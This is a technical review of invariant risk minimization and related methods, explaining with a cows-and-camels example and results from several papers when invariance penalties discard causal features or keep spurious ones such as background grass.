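One student in the IRM paper's dialogue holds that the label follows from the picture, and disagrees with Schölkopf by name. On this view, P(Y | X) should stay fixed as long as annotators in every environment follow the same rule.

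Both accounts can be right, because one takes "cow" as the name of a species and the other as the word an annotator typed. But the annotator account supports a fixed link only between the whole picture and the label. Even if an annotator who sees the entire animal labels every picture correctly, the probability of "cow" given the outline alone will still fall from 90% to 50%, because the rest of the animal also influenced the label. Even the whole picture has no fixed link to the label if annotators use base rates, as they may. Someone who has labelled camels all morning might reasonably call the next blurred shape a camel.

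In the dialogue, the other student remarks that if annotation makes P(Y | X) stable, ordinary training already has a good chance of succeeding. She expects invariance to help more where the label does not come from the picture, such as an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy. But there the tumour causes the shadow on the X-ray, and the shadow is an imperfect cue. A hospital with more tumours will have a higher P(tumour | shadow), so a genuine sign of disease can fail IRM's invariance condition in the type of problem where she hopes to use it.

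Schölkopf and colleagues also derive a prediction that bears on whether pictures cause labels or labels cause pictures. If pictures cause labels, extra unlabelled pictures should not help a classifier learn the labelling rule, since how common each kind of picture is gives no information about the rule. If labels cause pictures, the extra pictures can help, for example by showing that animals fall into two clusters. They found support for this in a meta-analysis of results from three other studies. The evidence is indirect, because the meta-analysis tests their independence assumption along with the direction of cause.

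### Choosing a penalty to match the direction

The direction affects which penalty is safe to use, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show. They start from a factor Z that a person has named in advance as something that should not affect the prediction. For the cow, Z would be the ground. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

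f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the picture as it would have been with ground z and everything else unchanged. The same cow should get the same score on grass and on sand.

Nobody has the second photograph, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences that can be tested on ordinary data. If the label causes the features, an invariant predictor's scores must be independent of the ground within each class. Cows on grass then get the same spread of scores as cows on sand, and camels on grass the same spread as camels on sand. If the features cause the label, and some outside factor influences both the label and the ground, the scores must be independent of the ground across all the pictures together. If the features cause the label but the correlation between label and ground comes from how people selected the data, the scores must again be independent of the ground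 within each class, provided the correlation is purely spurious.

Using the wrong requirement can penalize a perfect cow detector. In the original country, where 80% of cows and 20% of camels stand on grass, such a detector answers "cow" for 80% of the pictures with grass and 20% of those with sand. Its answers do not depend on the ground within each class, so it meets the within-class requirement, but they depend strongly on the ground across all pictures. A penalty on that overall dependence would push the detector towards worse answers, even though the detector never uses grass. Veitch and colleagues warn that a mismatched penalty may discard more information than necessary or fail to produce the intended invariance.

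In their experiments, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on Amazon clothing reviews in which they had marked the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal correlated with the score. A reviewer writes the text to explain the score, so the label causes the features. The researchers then switched the marks and counted how often the predicted label changed. With the within-class penalty, the best rate was 1.4%, with little loss of accuracy. With the mismatched penalty, applied over all reviews, the best rate was 2.8%, and strong versions badly reduced accuracy. In another test, on natural reviews, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than a model with no penalty.

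The matching penalty can do harm if it is too strong. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence contradicts or follows from the other, a moderate within-class penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, but too strong a penalty made the model give the same answer for every input. The approach also assumes that features unaffected by the ground are statistically independent of it, which may not hold for real herds. If farmers keep a black-and-white breed on pasture and a brown one on dry land, coat pattern is correlated with the ground even though the ground did not cause it. Veitch and colleagues admit that their procedure discards too much in such cases.

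Their guarantee for new conditions does not cover the mixed and camel regions, because it applies only when both sets of data have the same distribution of labels. They assume this because a change in base rates alters a predictor's error even without a spurious correlation. Their method also needs a record of the ground in each picture rather than of the environment.

### Matching features when base rates differ

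An older family of methods is designed to make the features themselves look the same in every environment. These methods are usually used for domain adaptation, where a learner has labelled pictures from one place and unlabelled pictures from another. One network extracts features, a second is trained to predict from them which place a picture came from, and the features are adjusted until the second network fails. Researchers hope that a classifier trained on the labelled pictures will then work in the other place.

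Unequal base rates defeat this plan. A perfect cow detector says "cow" for 50% of the mixed region's pictures and 10% of the camel region's, so its output reveals the region. If the features have the same distribution in both regions, any classifier built on them must answer "cow" equally often in both. Call that share r. The error in a region is at least the gap between r and the true share of cows, so the two errors add up to at least

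|0.5 − r| + |r − 0.1| ≥ 0.4.

A classifier that is perfect in the mixed region must be wrong about at least 40% of the camel region. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove a general lower bound of this kind for every method that matches feature distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states that, as a result, aligning the features better increases the combined error when the label distributions differ.

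Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar example against these methods, with base rates of one half in the first environment and nine tenths in the second. They say that accuracy in the second will be at most 20%, which looks like a mistake. A classifier that is right about every picture in the first environment labels half of the pictures in the second as positive, and if all of those positive labels are right, its accuracy is 60%. Their conclusion still holds, because ordinary training would do better in their example.

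Matching can also fail when base rates are equal. In a counterexample from Zhao and colleagues, inputs in one place are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. In the other place they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" makes no mistakes in either place. Shifting the first group up by 1 and the second down by 1 matches them perfectly, since both then fill the interval from 0 to 1. But label 1 now covers the upper half of one group and the lower half of the other, as if one region's cows had been matched to the other region's camels. Any classifier applied to the shifted inputs is wrong about each point in exactly one of the two places, so its two error rates add up to 1.

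### A test with unequal classes

In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested IRM on a version of Colored MNIST in which label 1 made up 90% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the mildest setting they tabulate, 80% of the images with label 1 were green in one environment and blue in the other, while 80% of those with label 0 were red in both. IRM reached 58.0% accuracy on new data, compared with 73.1% for a model trained on greyscale images. With stronger colour correlations, IRM's accuracy fell to about 50%.

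Guo and colleagues say the problem is that the colours reveal the environment. The invariance condition compares only feature values that occur in more than one environment. If a network represents the environments differently, they share no values to compare, and the network can predict 90% of the labels from the environment alone. The link between shape and label cannot be invariant here, although Guo and colleagues describe it that way. If label 1 had a fixed 75% or 25% chance given the shape, it could never make up 90% of an environment. Assuming that a quarter of each label's images have the wrong shape, the chance of label 1 given its usual shape is 96% in one environment and 25% in the other, so the digit's shape also fails the invariance condition.

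They also repeated the minority class until both classes were equally common, and IRM did not improve. But after balancing, red appears in 80% of the images with label 0 and 10% of those with label 1, in both environments. Redness then satisfies the condition perfectly and predicts 85% of the labels, compared with 75% for shape, so even a flawless version of IRM should choose it. The experiment shows that IRM can fail badly when classes are unequal, but it does not show how much of the failure comes from the base rates.

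Adding a penalty on differences between environments in the features given the label raised IRM's accuracy from 58.0% to 70.2%. Training with that penalty but without IRM's own penalty gave 30.4%, about the same as ordinary training, probably because redness also has the same distribution given the label in both environments.

### Cows that are harder to see

The condition can still hold when poor visibility leaves pictures recognizably blurred, like the smudges above, but it can fail when an animal looks like another species. Suppose half the animals in each of two regions are cows and all the labels are correct, but bad light makes 5% of the animals in one region and 20% in the other look like the wrong species. An animal that looks like a cow is then a cow 95% of the time in the first region and 80% in the second. Annotators who swap 5% and 20% of the labels would produce the same figures,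 and the penalties shrink the cow's weight in exactly the same way.

Jin and colleagues study a milder form of noise, such as snow covering a dog's coat in one environment and water soaking it in another. Their model has two features, shape and colour, each with a value of +1 or −1. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in both training environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The learner receives both features only after the same random number has been added to each. This number has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in one environment, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the other.

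The loss is half the squared error, measured on clean data. The colours match the label 30% of the time in one test and 10% in another.

| Rule learned from the noisy environments | Loss with training colours | Loss with reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule, shape only | 0.1805 | 0.1805 |
| ERM | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.30 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| V-REx, unlimited penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 |

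A model that always answers zero gets a loss of 0.50, so both methods had discarded the shape as well as the colour. ERM, which used both features, did better even with the colours reversed. Without the noise, V-REx had found the ideal rule.

Noise makes a measurement of shape less reliable, which lowers the best weight for a rule that uses shape alone to 0.762 in one environment and 0.777 in the other. Only a weight of zero satisfies IRMv1 in both, but the two best weights are so close that the penalty is tiny. A model given only the shape would not drop to near zero until the penalty weight λ passed roughly 9,000, compared with 22 in the wrong-label example. In Jin and colleagues' simulation with both features, IRMv1 reached zero only when λ was above 2^25.3, or about 40 million, and before that it had come to rely more on colour.

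They also calculate that zero is the only rule that fully satisfies either penalty, but this holds only for rules based on shape alone. Weights of 0.8 on shape and 0.4 on colour give a loss of 0.2096 in both noisy environments, so they satisfy the V-REx penalty as fully as zero does. Weights of about 0.42 on shape and 0.46 on colour bring the IRMv1 penalty to zero, with far less error than the zero rule. The noise therefore did not make the collapse in the simulations inevitable, and the collapse resulted from where the optimization ended up. The better IRMv1 solution is still hardly a success, since it follows the colour whenever colour and shape disagree.

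Jin and colleagues added noise to the images in one Colored MNIST training environment and left the other clean. They tested on clean images with the colours reversed and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Method | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 36.9% | 31.2% |
| V-REx | 69.0% | 43.2% | 33.0% |

The noise removed nearly all of the advantage of IRMv1 and V-REx over ordinary training. The networks scored well below 50%, which means they were following the reversed colours. A network that had collapsed and ignored its input would have scored about 50%. Guo and colleagues' explanation may apply here. If only one environment is noisy, the network can use the noise to identify which environment an image came from and learn a separate use of colour for each. Jin and colleagues' correlation penalty held up better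 than either method on the noisy data.

### A model too simple for the cause

Requiring invariance can also discard the true cause when the model cannot express how that cause affects the target. In an example from the IRM paper's dialogue, the target is Y = X², where X is spread symmetrically around zero and only the width of the spread differs between environments. X is the only cause of Y and determines it completely. But if the model can only multiply X by a number, the only invariant rule is to multiply it by zero. X and −X give the same Y, so no sloping line through zero predicts Y better than a flat one.

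Ordinary least squares also gives a slope of zero here, so this is not yet an argument against invariance. The methods give different results if the environments cover different parts of the curve. Let X be normally distributed around 1 in one environment and around 2 in the other. The best straight line has a slope of 2 in the first and 4 in the second, since the curve gets steeper. Ordinary training would produce a compromise that predicts fairly well over that range. An invariance method would detect that the best line changes between environments, although the law connecting X to Y does not. A model that could square its input would fit both environments without error and pass the invariance test.

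A small image classifier could have the same problem with cows. If it can only learn a crude outline, that outline might fit cows photographed from the side in one region much better than cows photographed head-on in another. Because the outline would be an imperfect cue, it would also fail the exact condition wherever cows were rarer. For models with little capacity, the students in the dialogue recommend using cross-validation to lower the weight of the invariance penalty and falling back on ERM.

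## The opposite error: keeping grass

Invariance methods can also leave a classifier relying on grass. In test results, this error looks much like discarding the cow's features, because both make the classifier do badly on images of cows on beaches. The two errors need different remedies, since a stronger penalty can remove the reliance on grass but can also remove any cow features the classifier still uses.

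### Grass that looks the same everywhere

Suppose that in both countries, the ground matches the label in 85% of the pictures and the animal's visible features match it in 75%. Both clues pass the invariance condition. Following the ground gives 15% errors and following the animal gives 25%, so IRM keeps the ground, just as ERM does. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proves for a linear model that no amount of data can identify the invariant features in this situation, so adding more dairy regions with the same backgrounds would not help.

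Small differences between environments may not be enough to rule out grass either. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) argues that when training environments are very similar, IRMv1's penalty can be small for a model built on spurious features, then become large in a test environment. If 84% of grass pictures show cows in one country and 86% do in the other, a model that uses only the ground has a penalty of about 0.0006. In a country where only 10% do, the same model's squared derivative is about 1.7.

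### More backgrounds than countries

Real scenes contain many background features, and a combination of them can be stable even if each one varies. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse this with a simple model of the data:

y = +1 (cow) with probability η, otherwise −1

z_c = y·μ_c + noise with variance σ_c²

z_e = y·μ_e + noise with variance σ_e²

x = f(z_c, z_e)

Here z_c is a list of numbers describing the animal, z_e is a list of d_e numbers describing the background, and the picture x combines the two. Only μ_e and σ_e differ between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each of E training environments.

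Suppose f, the function that maps animal and background features to the image, is linear. If the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of background features, d_e, IRM finds the best rule based on the animal alone, apart from degenerate cases. If E ≤ d_e and the background averages μ_e are linearly independent, some rule that uses the background also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower error than the best animal-only rule.

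An example with two background features, grass and blue sky, shows why. The table gives each feature's average in cow pictures. Camel pictures have the same averages with opposite signs, and all the noise has variance 1.

| | Grass | Blue sky | Grass + sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New country | −2 | −1 | −3 |

With only the first two countries, grass and sky each fail the check, but their sum passes. Suppose the animal contributes one number with average 1 and variance 1. Using that number alone gets 16% of the pictures wrong. Using the sum as well lowers the error to about 1% in both countries, so IRM uses it, and V-REx doesn't penalize it because the error is the same in both. In the new country, the same rule gets 93% of the pictures wrong. Adding the third country to the training data would have prevented this,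 because no combination of grass and sky is equally informative in all three.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a rule using only the background can satisfy the constraint and beat the best animal-only rule in training. In this example, the sum does both, with a 1.7% error rate.

The experiments in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* fit this count. On a linear version of the spirals task, IRMv1 approached the best possible result once there was about one more environment than there were spurious dimensions. This requirement is hard to meet with photographs, because the environments may be only a handful of countries or cameras, and they would have to outnumber all the features of the scenery that might correlate with the label.

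For nonlinear f, even that many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that works like this:

1. In the space of background features, draw a ball around the average background of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its pictures.
2. If a picture's background falls inside a ball, use only the animal.
3. Otherwise, use the animal and the background together, as ERM would.

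With 100 background features and balls of a suitable size, at most about four training pictures in a million fall outside the balls. The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties both shrink with the square of that fraction. A beach unlike any training background falls outside every ball, so the classifier behaves there like one trained with ERM. If the background's link to the label reverses strongly enough, the classifier gets roughly 97.5% of the pictures wrong.

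This proves that the classifier can score almost the same as a good one on the training objective. It doesn't prove that gradient descent would find this classifier, and its rule would be an odd one for a network to learn. The penalty constrains the model only near the backgrounds it has seen in training. If the training environments cover all the backgrounds the model will encounter, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do about as well as training with the penalty.

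### A mixture that IRMv1 accepts

IRMv1 can keep grass even when IRM's original condition would reject it. Kamath and colleagues show this with an example in which an animal's shape X₁, the ground X₂ and a label Y each equal +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of the pictures in both training environments. The ground disagrees with it in 20% of the pictures in the first environment and 25% in the second, so shape predicts the label better in both.

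For the rule aX₁ + bX₂ and half the squared error as the loss, IRMv1's derivative is zero when

a² + b² − 0.8a + g·b(1.6a − 1) = 0,

where g is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Both equations can hold only if b(1.6a − 1) = 0. Setting b = 0 leaves the zero rule and 0.8X₁, which is the rule IRM is meant to find. But a = 0.625 also works, with b = ±0.33.

| Rule | Weight on shape | Weight on ground | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Loss when the ground disagrees 90% of the time |
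|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mixture has a lower training loss than 0.8X₁, so IRMv1 selects it and relies on the ground more than ERM does. As the penalty weight λ rises, the weight on the ground increases smoothly from 0.25 to 0.33.

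The mixture incurs no IRMv1 penalty because scaling all its scores up or down together would not reduce the loss in either environment. In the first environment, the mixture is slightly too confident when shape and ground agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and the effects of these two errors on the derivative cancel. IRM's full condition compares each score separately, so it would detect both errors. Adding environments doesn't help, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the shared scale is zero for every value of g. IRMv1 still selects the mixture as long as the ground disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in every training environment.

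In this example, keeping grass harms the model's confidence but not its accuracy. All three informative rules give a score with the same sign as the shape, so each still classifies the animal correctly in 90% of the test pictures.

The extra solutions exist only if shape disagrees with fewer than 14.6% of the labels (or more than 85.4%). In the original Colored MNIST, shape disagreed with 25% of the labels, so that experiment could not have revealed the problem. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the new rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed the digit and its colour separately.

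Exact IRM can also select a poor feature. In another of their examples, two features both satisfy its condition, and IRM selects the one with the lower training error, even though that feature has the higher error in some unseen environments.

### When the animal settles the label

Ahuja and colleagues distinguish two kinds of causal features. Features are fully informative if, once they are known, nothing else in the picture helps predict the label, and partially informative if something else still does. The cow's features in a clear photograph are fully informative. The digit's shape in Colored MNIST is only partially informative, because colour depends on the label after the random flips.

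Fully informative features sound ideal, but they leave a classifier free to use grass without making any training errors. Let x be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, let g be 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and answer "cow" whenever

x + 0.9g > 0.95.

This rule correctly classifies all four combinations of animal and ground. Its error is zero in every environment, whatever share of the cows stands on grass, so it satisfies IRM's condition when the loss is the share of wrong answers. Even infinitely many such environments would not reveal its reliance on grass. But on ground a little greener than any in training, with g = 1.2, a camel scores 1.08 and the rule labels it a cow.

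In their linear model, Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed if the test contains only combinations of animal and background that were possible in training. Both fail if the backgrounds can go outside the training range. They also tested IRM on two versions of Colored MNIST. In the original, where the digits are partially informative, IRM again beat ERM by about 50 points. In a version with fully informative digits, IRM scored 61.5% and ERM scored 60.3%.

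Invariance methods have little advantage over ordinary training if the animal is always clear. If it is sometimes unclear, they may reject grass, but the cow's own features can then fail the invariance condition in environments where cows are rarer.

### Backgrounds that fit the training pictures

When there are few pictures and many background measurements, the background can predict every training label by chance. A rule that uses the background this way has zero error in every training environment, so neither IRMv1 nor V-REx penalizes it. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* gives this as a reason IRM may use spurious features in its cows-and-camels problem.

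In that problem, each "picture" has five numbers for the animal and five for the background. The three environments have 10,000 training pictures each, and the background fits the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of them, respectively. The animal's numbers completely determine the label. For the test, the experimenters shuffle the backgrounds among the pictures, so a model that ignores them loses no accuracy. The last two columns below are calculated from the problem's settings.

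| Share of cows | ERM error | IRMv1 error | AND-mask error | Rule that reads only the background | Always naming the commoner animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 43% | 42% | 43% | 30% |
| 50% | 47% | 50% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 30% |

IRMv1's errors match those of a rule that uses only the background, so IRMv1 kept the grass features and made almost no use of the cow's.

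Accidental fitting is unlikely to be the cause in this table. About 900 of the 30,000 training pictures have the "wrong" background, and five background numbers are far too few to fit them all. A more likely cause is that the animal's numbers are small in scale, so gradient descent is slow to use them. The experimenters also chose each method's settings using validation data with the original backgrounds, which favored models that relied on grass.

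### Features that take too long to find

Finding the cow's features may take too much computation even when the environments differ enough, the data are plentiful and only those features are both invariant and predictive. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* constructs such a case, in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few measurements out of many. Another measurement, which corresponds to the grass, correlates with the label with a strength that varies between environments.

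An exhaustive search finds the hidden combination from a moderate number of examples, but the number of candidates grows very quickly. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 relevant measurements from 1,000. The paper proves that any method that finds this combination in polynomial time would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that the paper assumes is hard. The result holds with only two environments, and adding more would not remove the difficulty.

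The theorem depends on that assumption, which is motivated by the planted clique problem. The problem starts with a random network in which each pair of points has an even chance of being linked. Someone then picks a group of points and links every pair in it, and the task is to find the group. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* describes a fast method for finding groups larger than a constant times √n, where n is the number of points, and a conjecture that much smaller groups are hard to find. That conjecture is unproved, and the paper on spurious correlations does not claim that its assumption follows from it.

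The difficulty here also differs from the others in this section, because grass is easy to detect in the construction. Its correlation with the label plainly changes across environments. But a fast method cannot find the animal's features, so it could reject the grass and have nothing to use instead.

In separate simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Those simulations do not use the theorem's construction, and nobody has shown that photographs of cows are hard in this sense.

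### Telling the two errors apart

The most direct test uses pairs of edited pictures. One pair shows the same cow on grass and on sand, and another shows a cow and a camel on the same patch of ground.

| Model | Training accuracy | Penalty in training | Penalty in a new environment | Answer when only the ground changes | Answer when only the animal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cow's features | High if the animals are clear | Near zero if their link to the label is stable | Near zero if the link still holds | Same | Changes |
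| Keeps grass | Often close to ERM's | Can be near zero | Large if the link with grass has changed | Often changes | Changes less often, or never |
| Has collapsed | Share of the commonest class | Near zero | Often near zero | Same | Same |

Training accuracy is good for detecting a collapse but less useful for detecting whether a model relies on grass. When the animals are easy to see, a model that uses only the cow and one that also uses grass can both score nearly 100%. The value of the penalty during training is even less informative, because it can be close to zero for both of these models and for a collapsed one.

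Swapping only the ground can mislead too. A collapsed model gives the same answer to every picture, so it passes that test perfectly, and the test has to swap the animal as well. Accuracy on shuffled backgrounds also can't distinguish a collapsed model from one that uses only the ground. In the environment above with 50% cows, both are wrong half the time. Reversing the backgrounds separates them, because the model that uses the ground then falls below chance while the collapsed model stays at chance.

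*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* recommends measuring, before training, how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If no correlation varies much, the environments are probably too similar to reveal that grass is a spurious feature. However, the measurement cannot show which of the varying features is the grass. In the example with 5% and 20% wrong labels, the cow's correlation with the label varies more (from 0.9 to 0.6) than that of grass that matches 80% and 90% of the labels (from 0.6 to 0.8).

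Raising λ in response to poor results on beaches helps if the grass's link to the label varies across environments and the penalty was too weak to remove the grass. In the two-bit example, raising λ makes the model rely on the ground more. If the cow's link to the label varies, raising λ can cause a collapse to the empty model, because the penalty grows for every informative model but stays at zero for the empty one.

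Chance variation between samples is enough to cause this. Kamath and colleagues started with three environments in which shape disagrees with exactly 25% of the labels, then changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar changes for colour. Sampling errors of that size are typical with about 7,500 pictures per environment. For small λ, IRMv1 gave nearly the same results as before, but above a certain λ it abruptly switched to the zero rule. A model given only the shape would switch at a λ of roughly 7,400. A sudden drop in training accuracy to the share of the most common class, as λ rises, is therefore a sign that the penalty is already too strong.

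The effect of IRMv1 also depends on how much ordinary training comes first. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves for a simplified network that applying IRMv1 from the first step suppresses the learning of all features, however many environments there are. After enough ordinary training, the same penalty strengthened the invariant features and weakened the spurious ones. If a model collapses when trained from scratch with the penalty, repeating the run from an ordinarily trained network is worth trying before blaming the labels or collecting data from more countries.

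## What experiments show about the cost in practice

On real photographs, invariance methods have not reliably beaten ordinary training. This could be because they discarded causal features, but it could also be because the network still relied on the background, the settings were badly chosen, or the background was still useful in the test data. Most experiments report only accuracy, which is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

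### The DomainBed comparison

Most later papers cite the comparison that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) published as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Both also co-wrote the IRM paper, so they had no obvious motive to make IRM look bad. Earlier papers had used different networks and datasets, and some did not explain how they chose their settings, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared set of datasets and tuning rules.

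DomainBed has seven image datasets, each with several environments. Two are variants of MNIST, one comes from Beery's camera traps, and the rest combine photograph collections or different styles of picture. The experimenters trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out. For each left-out environment, they tried 20 random settings of each of nine methods. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

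With settings chosen on held-out pictures from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, either with this way of choosing settings or with the two others tested.

Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same kinds of object in photographs, sketches and other styles. IRM scored 35.7% there and ERM 41.2%. Over the other six datasets, IRM trailed by only 0.2 points on average. Group DRO, which has no invariance penalty and gives more weight to environments with large errors, did worse than IRM on DomainNet, at 33.7%. So a method can evidently lose this much accuracy on DomainNet even if it has no rule for rejecting unstable features.

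When settings were chosen on the test environment, IRM scored slightly higher than ERM, at 69.2% to 68.9%, but only because of the coloured digits, where it scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. On the other six datasets it was 1.8 points behind. When settings were chosen on the training environments, IRM scored only 51.8% on the coloured digits, even though the networks came from the same pool as those behind the 70.2%. The shortfall was therefore due to selection, since training had produced networks that resisted colour but the selection rule did not pick them.

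Shahtalebi and colleagues tabulate later scores on the same benchmark, including the AND-mask.

| Method | Seven datasets, settings chosen on training environments | Camera traps, same rule | Seven datasets, settings chosen on the test environment | Camera traps, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 46.1% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 47.6% | 66.9% | 50.5% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 46.4% | 68.2% | 51.4% |
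| AND-mask | 65.5% | 44.6% | 67.5% | 49.8% |

The camera-trap dataset is the closest of these to the cow example. With settings chosen on the training environments, IRM scores 1.5 points higher than ERM, which is less than the standard error of 1.8 on ERM's score. With settings chosen on the test environment, ERM scores between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than all three methods, and the standard errors are well below one point.

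The AND-mask's scores provide little evidence about the warning that it might discard the features of cows, because that warning concerned a mask that treats every picture as an environment, and here each environment is a whole domain. Several of the datasets have four domains, which leaves three for training. The average of three signs can only be 1/3 or 1 in either direction, so any threshold above one third requires all three domains to agree. Even if a fifth of the labels in each domain were wrong at random, the average gradient for the cow's shape would initially point the right way in all three, so the mask would keep it.

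Shahtalebi and colleagues describe another weakness that could lower the mask's scores. The mask filters updates but adds nothing to the training objective, so a network that has already learned the shared features keeps training as long as its error is above zero. They call this behaviour self-destructive because further training to reduce the error can move the network away from a solution that generalizes.

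### What the benchmark leaves out

DomainBed's real datasets may not pose the problem that IRM was designed to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, outside Colored MNIST, changing domains alters how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels. That leaves invariance methods without a clear advantage over ERM. They also ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognize cartoons. A low score on cartoons need not mean that the network relied on the background or discarded features of the animal.

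Their version of ERM was also unusually strong. It averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with 84.5% for the best published method they list. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and recolours the training pictures. They describe augmentation as a way to remove features, since a model cannot rely on a colour that keeps changing. Well-built ordinary training may therefore already do some of what IRM is meant to do.

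Bersch and colleagues measured a partial dependence on background in current image models, which fits this explanation. They kept the object and replaced the scene, so they can attribute the lost accuracy to the background. That attribution isn't possible when comparing CLIP's results on camera traps from two continents.

### Adding wrong labels to real pictures

Qiao and Low tested whether IRM and V-REx resist wrong labels, a benefit that benchmarks with clean labels might have hidden. They predicted that it would exist, reasoning that a network has to memorize each wrong label separately and that the penalties discourage memorizing.

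In one analysis of IRMv1, the update from a single picture equals ERM's update multiplied by a factor. Under a strong penalty, the factor turns negative once the score for the recorded label rises past a small threshold, and training then pushes the score back down. With a penalty weight of 100, this happens when the model gives the recorded label a probability of only about 50.3%. The real penalty averages over an environment before squaring, so the formula exaggerates the effect on any one picture. But it suggests that the penalty can do harm as well as good, since it also pushes down the scores of correct labels.

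The prediction held on coloured digits. With 25% of the labels wrong and four times the usual training, ERM memorized the errors, while IRM and V-REx mostly did not.

For real pictures, Qiao and Low used Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Qiao and Low divided each dataset into environments in two ways. In the first, each of the four combinations of label and background (or label and gender) was its own environment. In the second, there were two environments, each containing a mixture of the combinations, with twice as many of the unusual ones in one as in the other. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination before and after they made 10% of the training labels wrong.

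| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, four environments | 86.7% → 61.4% | 87.0% → 58.8% | 87.4% → 59.2% |
| Waterbirds, two environments | 81.5% → 64.6% | 78.5% → 63.3% | 78.3% → 66.6% |
| CelebA, four environments | 88.1% → 63.1% | 88.0% → 59.3% | 89.3% → 60.2% |
| CelebA, two environments | 71.7% → 65.4% | 75.4% → 62.4% | 73.9% → 69.9% |

With wrong labels, IRM scored 1.3 to 3.8 points below ERM in all four rows. V-REx beat ERM in both two-environment versions but lost to it in both four-environment versions. On the camera traps and three other DomainBed datasets, Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, was the best method with wrong labels, followed closely by ERM.

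Qiao and Low used the same label error rate in every training environment, so the bird's own features should have satisfied the invariance condition. Uneven label quality therefore cannot explain IRM's losses.

The design of the environments offers other explanations. In the four-environment versions, Qiao and Low's form of ERM gives each environment equal weight. Waterbirds and landbirds then appear equally often on water, so the background no longer predicts the bird and the penalties have little left to remove. In the two-environment versions, the link between background and label differs by less than two percentage points between environments, so there is very little difference to penalize. Qiao and Low suggest this too, and add that pretrained networks need so few training steps that they memorize little anyway.

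Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background reveals reliance on the background better than average accuracy does, but a low score could result from either that reliance or the loss of the bird's features.

### Choosing the causal features by hand

One way to avoid the ambiguity is for researchers to select the features themselves instead of leaving it to the algorithm. Nastl and Hardt did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using tabular data, where each feature is a named column such as age or education. For 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they sorted the columns using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner.

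For predicting diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causal, because both almost certainly influence the disease and it is hard to argue that the disease influences them. They counted obesity as only "arguably causal", since insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure was anti-causal, meaning diabetes contributes to it. Of the 25 columns, 4 were causal, 17 were at least arguably causal, and 6 were anti-causal.

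They then trained many kinds of model on each set of columns and tested them in the training domains and in new ones. In all 16 tasks, models with every column were more accurate in both than models with only causal columns. The models with every column also lost no more accuracy than the causal ones when moved to a new domain.

People chose which features to keep in this study, so no penalty could have discarded the cow. The study therefore measures what a nearly perfect filter would achieve, and the filtered models still predicted less well than models that used all the features. In the cow example, grass was still a useful clue in the new country. Nastl and Hardt do not take this as a refutation of the theory, which guarantees good performance under the worst possible shift. Real shifts may be much milder, and in their simulations causal features gave better predictions only when the shift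 was strong.

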